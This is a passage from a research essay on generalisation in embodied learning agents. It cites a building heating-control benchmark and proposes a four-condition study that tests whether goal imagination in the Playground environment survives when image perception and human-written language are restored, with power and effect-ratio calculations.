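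In *Building2Building*, Taboga, Veilleux and colleagues (2026) note that most benchmarks for generalisation come from video games and robotics, and consider it unclear whether progress on them extends to anything else. They also cite the concern that years of testing on the same benchmarks favour methods suited to them. As an alternative, they use heating and ventilation control. They generated 6,000 simulated buildings, from houses to medium-sized offices, and defined separate tests for new goals, new buildings, new sets of controls and new types of building.

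Heating control is one of the few areas in this debate with real-world evidence. Taboga and colleagues cite work in which policies trained in a simulator were transferred directly to real buildings, after researchers had calibrated the simulator to match them. But a policy trained for one building rarely works in another, and a review of more than a hundred real installations found inconsistent savings. The successful transfer depended on a simulator that closely copied its target, whereas Playground does not copy any particular environment.

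### A bridging study

The premise about transfer is testable for one mechanism at a time. A researcher could take a result from a small world, keep the rules, the goals and the control conditions, and restore perception and language separately. Goal imagination is a good candidate because its effect in Playground was large and its controls already exist. The study would need four versions of the same world:

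| | Small grammar | Sentences written by people |
|---|---|---|
| List of object features | the original Playground | language restored |
| Images | perception restored | both restored |

In each version, some agents would invent goals and others would not. A third group would practise random strings of words, as in the original study, because noise in training might help an agent that works from images even though it did not help one that works from a list.

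To restore perception, the simulator would draw each scene as an image from the same underlying state, so that all agents get the same levels. The policy and the reward function that judges invented goals both use this input, and the researcher should switch them to images separately. If imagination stops helping when only the reward function uses images, agents are probably rewarding themselves for the wrong outcomes. If it stops helping when only the policy uses images, the goals may be fine but too hard to carry out. Zhong and colleagues' household experiment suggests an intermediate step, where a trained detector supplies an imperfect list of objects.

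Natural language is harder to restore because the mechanism swaps words between sentences of the same form, and people rarely describe things in the same form twice. One solution is to let the agent invent goals in the small grammar and have people write several versions of each, so that the agent has to understand varied sentences but not produce them. Using a language model to invent the goals would be more natural, but it would be a different mechanism, and the model would already encode the fact that plants need water.

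The study should also report the ratio of the scores with and without imagination, as well as the difference in points. In the original results, this ratio is about 1.5. If using images halved both scores, they would be about 0.26 without imagination and 0.38 with it. The gain would fall from 25 points to 12.5, but the ratio would still be 1.5, which would suggest that the mechanism worked as before and perception reduced the gain. If the ratio fell towards 1, the mechanism would be working less well.

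Distinguishing a gain of 25 points from one of 12.5 takes about 20 runs per condition if the standard deviation between runs is 10 points. With three groups of agents in four versions of the world, that makes 240 runs, compared with 100 in the original study. The runs with images would also need more computation and probably more training, because agents learn more slowly from images. The researcher should therefore compare agents once their scores on the practised goals have levelled off, rather than after the same number of episodes.

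All four versions are necessary because an agent may be able to handle two difficulties separately but not together. An agent that knows what a cactus looks like can work out that "the spiky one" means a cactus, and one that knows what the phrase means can use it to pick out the cactus in an image. An agent that has to learn both at once may learn neither, and then it has no reliable way to judge the goals it invents.
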